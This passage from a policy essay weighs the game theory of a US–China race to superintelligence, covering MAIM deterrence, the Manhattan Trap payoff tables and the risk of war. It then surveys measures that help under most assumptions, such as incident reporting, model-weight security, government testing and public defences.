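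AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by arguing that states already have a strong incentive to threaten a rival's superintelligence project. This is plausible, and it makes MAIM useful as a warning about how governments might behave. MAIM is much less useful as a policy, because a mistake could start a war between two nuclear powers.

### The Manhattan Trap

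A different argument against racing starts from the racers' own beliefs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it disastrous. Their argument has six steps:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this.
2. A rival that knows this will see the project as a threat to its survival, and may attack it or steal from it.
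3. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap needed to outrun every rival would make it harder to control.
4. The few people in charge of such an AI could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.
5. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody built it, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.
6. Each government can check the other well enough to trust it.

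Anyone who believes that superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence should take the middle three steps seriously. But an official who only wants the world to buy American technology can favour speed without accepting the first step, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

The fifth step is the weakest. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a table in which each country gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and nothing if it holds back while the other races. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back:

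value of holding back = 10p

value of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

Holding back is the better choice whenever p, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a government needs very little trust in its rival. But this depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, the government would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. At 10 or more, it would race unless it was certain of this, and perhaps even then.

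Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by assuming that governments care mainly about survival, but the goal in the American AI Action Plan is "global dominance". A president who wants dominance and thinks losing control is unlikely could rationally value racing alone at well above 10.

They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it races, but a 20 per cent chance that China builds one if it holds back. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so the argument then depends on the last step, checking that the agreement is being kept.

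Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic in expecting a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when they were imagining a government programme. In 2026 the models closest to superintelligence are commercial products. The same model can write a customer's software and help design its own successor, so inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of work apart.

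Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a similar problem with their own table. They start with payoffs that favour racing, then lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the dangers, and the payoff when only one does, because a lead may not bring domination. In the resulting table, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 point for racing and none for holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

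The table leaves out their strongest reply, which is that a country's choice affects its rival's, and that they see little sign China is already racing for AGI. They also note that extinction could be much worse than the table allows, which would make racing alone less valuable. But they leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

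The test so far leaves out the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, argues that a country that joins the race could lose it, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so these papers are not three independent opinions.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons give generals less time to think, and a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments cannot measure each other's AI abilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. Even a mistaken fear that AI could find every submarine might tempt a government to fire first in a crisis.

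If slowing down makes war less likely, that benefit belongs on the left side of the test. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and the chance of nuclear war by 1, and that nuclear war would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The total benefit then equals a 2.5-point cut in the chance of catastrophe, which lowers the break-even figure from five to four.

Slowing down could also lead to war, because American leaders who then saw China catching up might consider an attack themselves. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, but they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The risk of war is therefore a strong reason not to make a sudden dash for superintelligence, but a weaker reason for America to slow down alone.

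No government can estimate the test's inputs precisely enough to tell whether a long slowdown would be worth it. But the test supports short delays while the US lead is comfortable, and longer ones only if China slows down too.

### Measures that help under most assumptions

Some measures are useful both to people who most fear China and to people who most fear AI. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six possible American strategies and called such measures "no-regret". Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also tried to turn a polarised argument into practical plans. "No-regret" is a little too strong, because each of the measures below has drawbacks and opponents.

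Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents would help a government whether it prioritizes safety or speed, because the reports would help it decide when to slow down and help it avoid a disaster that would force it to stop. Investigating and reporting incidents takes engineers' time, and reports can expose trade secrets or unrepaired flaws. The Trump administration says it wants companies to report incidents, but its campaign against state AI laws threatens California's existing reporting requirement. A federal law with the same requirement would remove much of that conflict.

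Better security for model weights would stop China from erasing the American lead with one theft, and stop criminals from removing a stolen model's safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where a company at level five could withstand the most capable governments. Moving up would take much longer than a few months. Katzke and Futerman point out that isolating computers and watching staff closely would slow research and might drive good researchers away.

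Few people openly oppose better security, but a company that is racing has little time to work on it. Better security should also make supporters of deterrence by sabotage uneasy, because a rival that can neither steal a project nor hack it has more reason to consider bombing it.

Government testing shows officials what AI models can do, which they need to know whether they plan to use the models, restrict them or defend against them. The $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs is about 0.015% of what four American companies planned to invest in AI in 2026. The main burden on developers would be time, up to 30 days per model under the present framework. Some resistance comes from inside the administration, whose officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. Free-market groups mostly accept voluntary testing but fear it will turn into licensing.

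**Sharing safety methods.** The United States has a selfish reason to help China keep control of its AI, because a loss of control there would hurt Americans too. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But a method for making AI follow instructions would also make it more useful to China's armed forces, so officials who want to widen the American lead are likely to object. Methods for testing models would be an easier place to start.

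**Strengthening public defences.** Hospitals, banks and power companies need to survive AI-assisted attacks, whoever made the model. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that stronger defences also help a country compete, because its net gain from AI is the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to the paper, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were even modestly better at managing these risks.

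Stronger defences might also make war less likely, because a country that expects to survive its rival's next breakthrough has less reason to attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to deter AI-fuelled conflict without interrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Stronger defences would work better against hackers and ordinary weapons than against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

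Public defences are probably the most expensive of these measures, because thousands of organisations have to replace old software, hire technicians and practise working without their computers. Hardly anyone opposes them in principle, but people object to paying for them, as the lack of new money in Trump's June order suggests.
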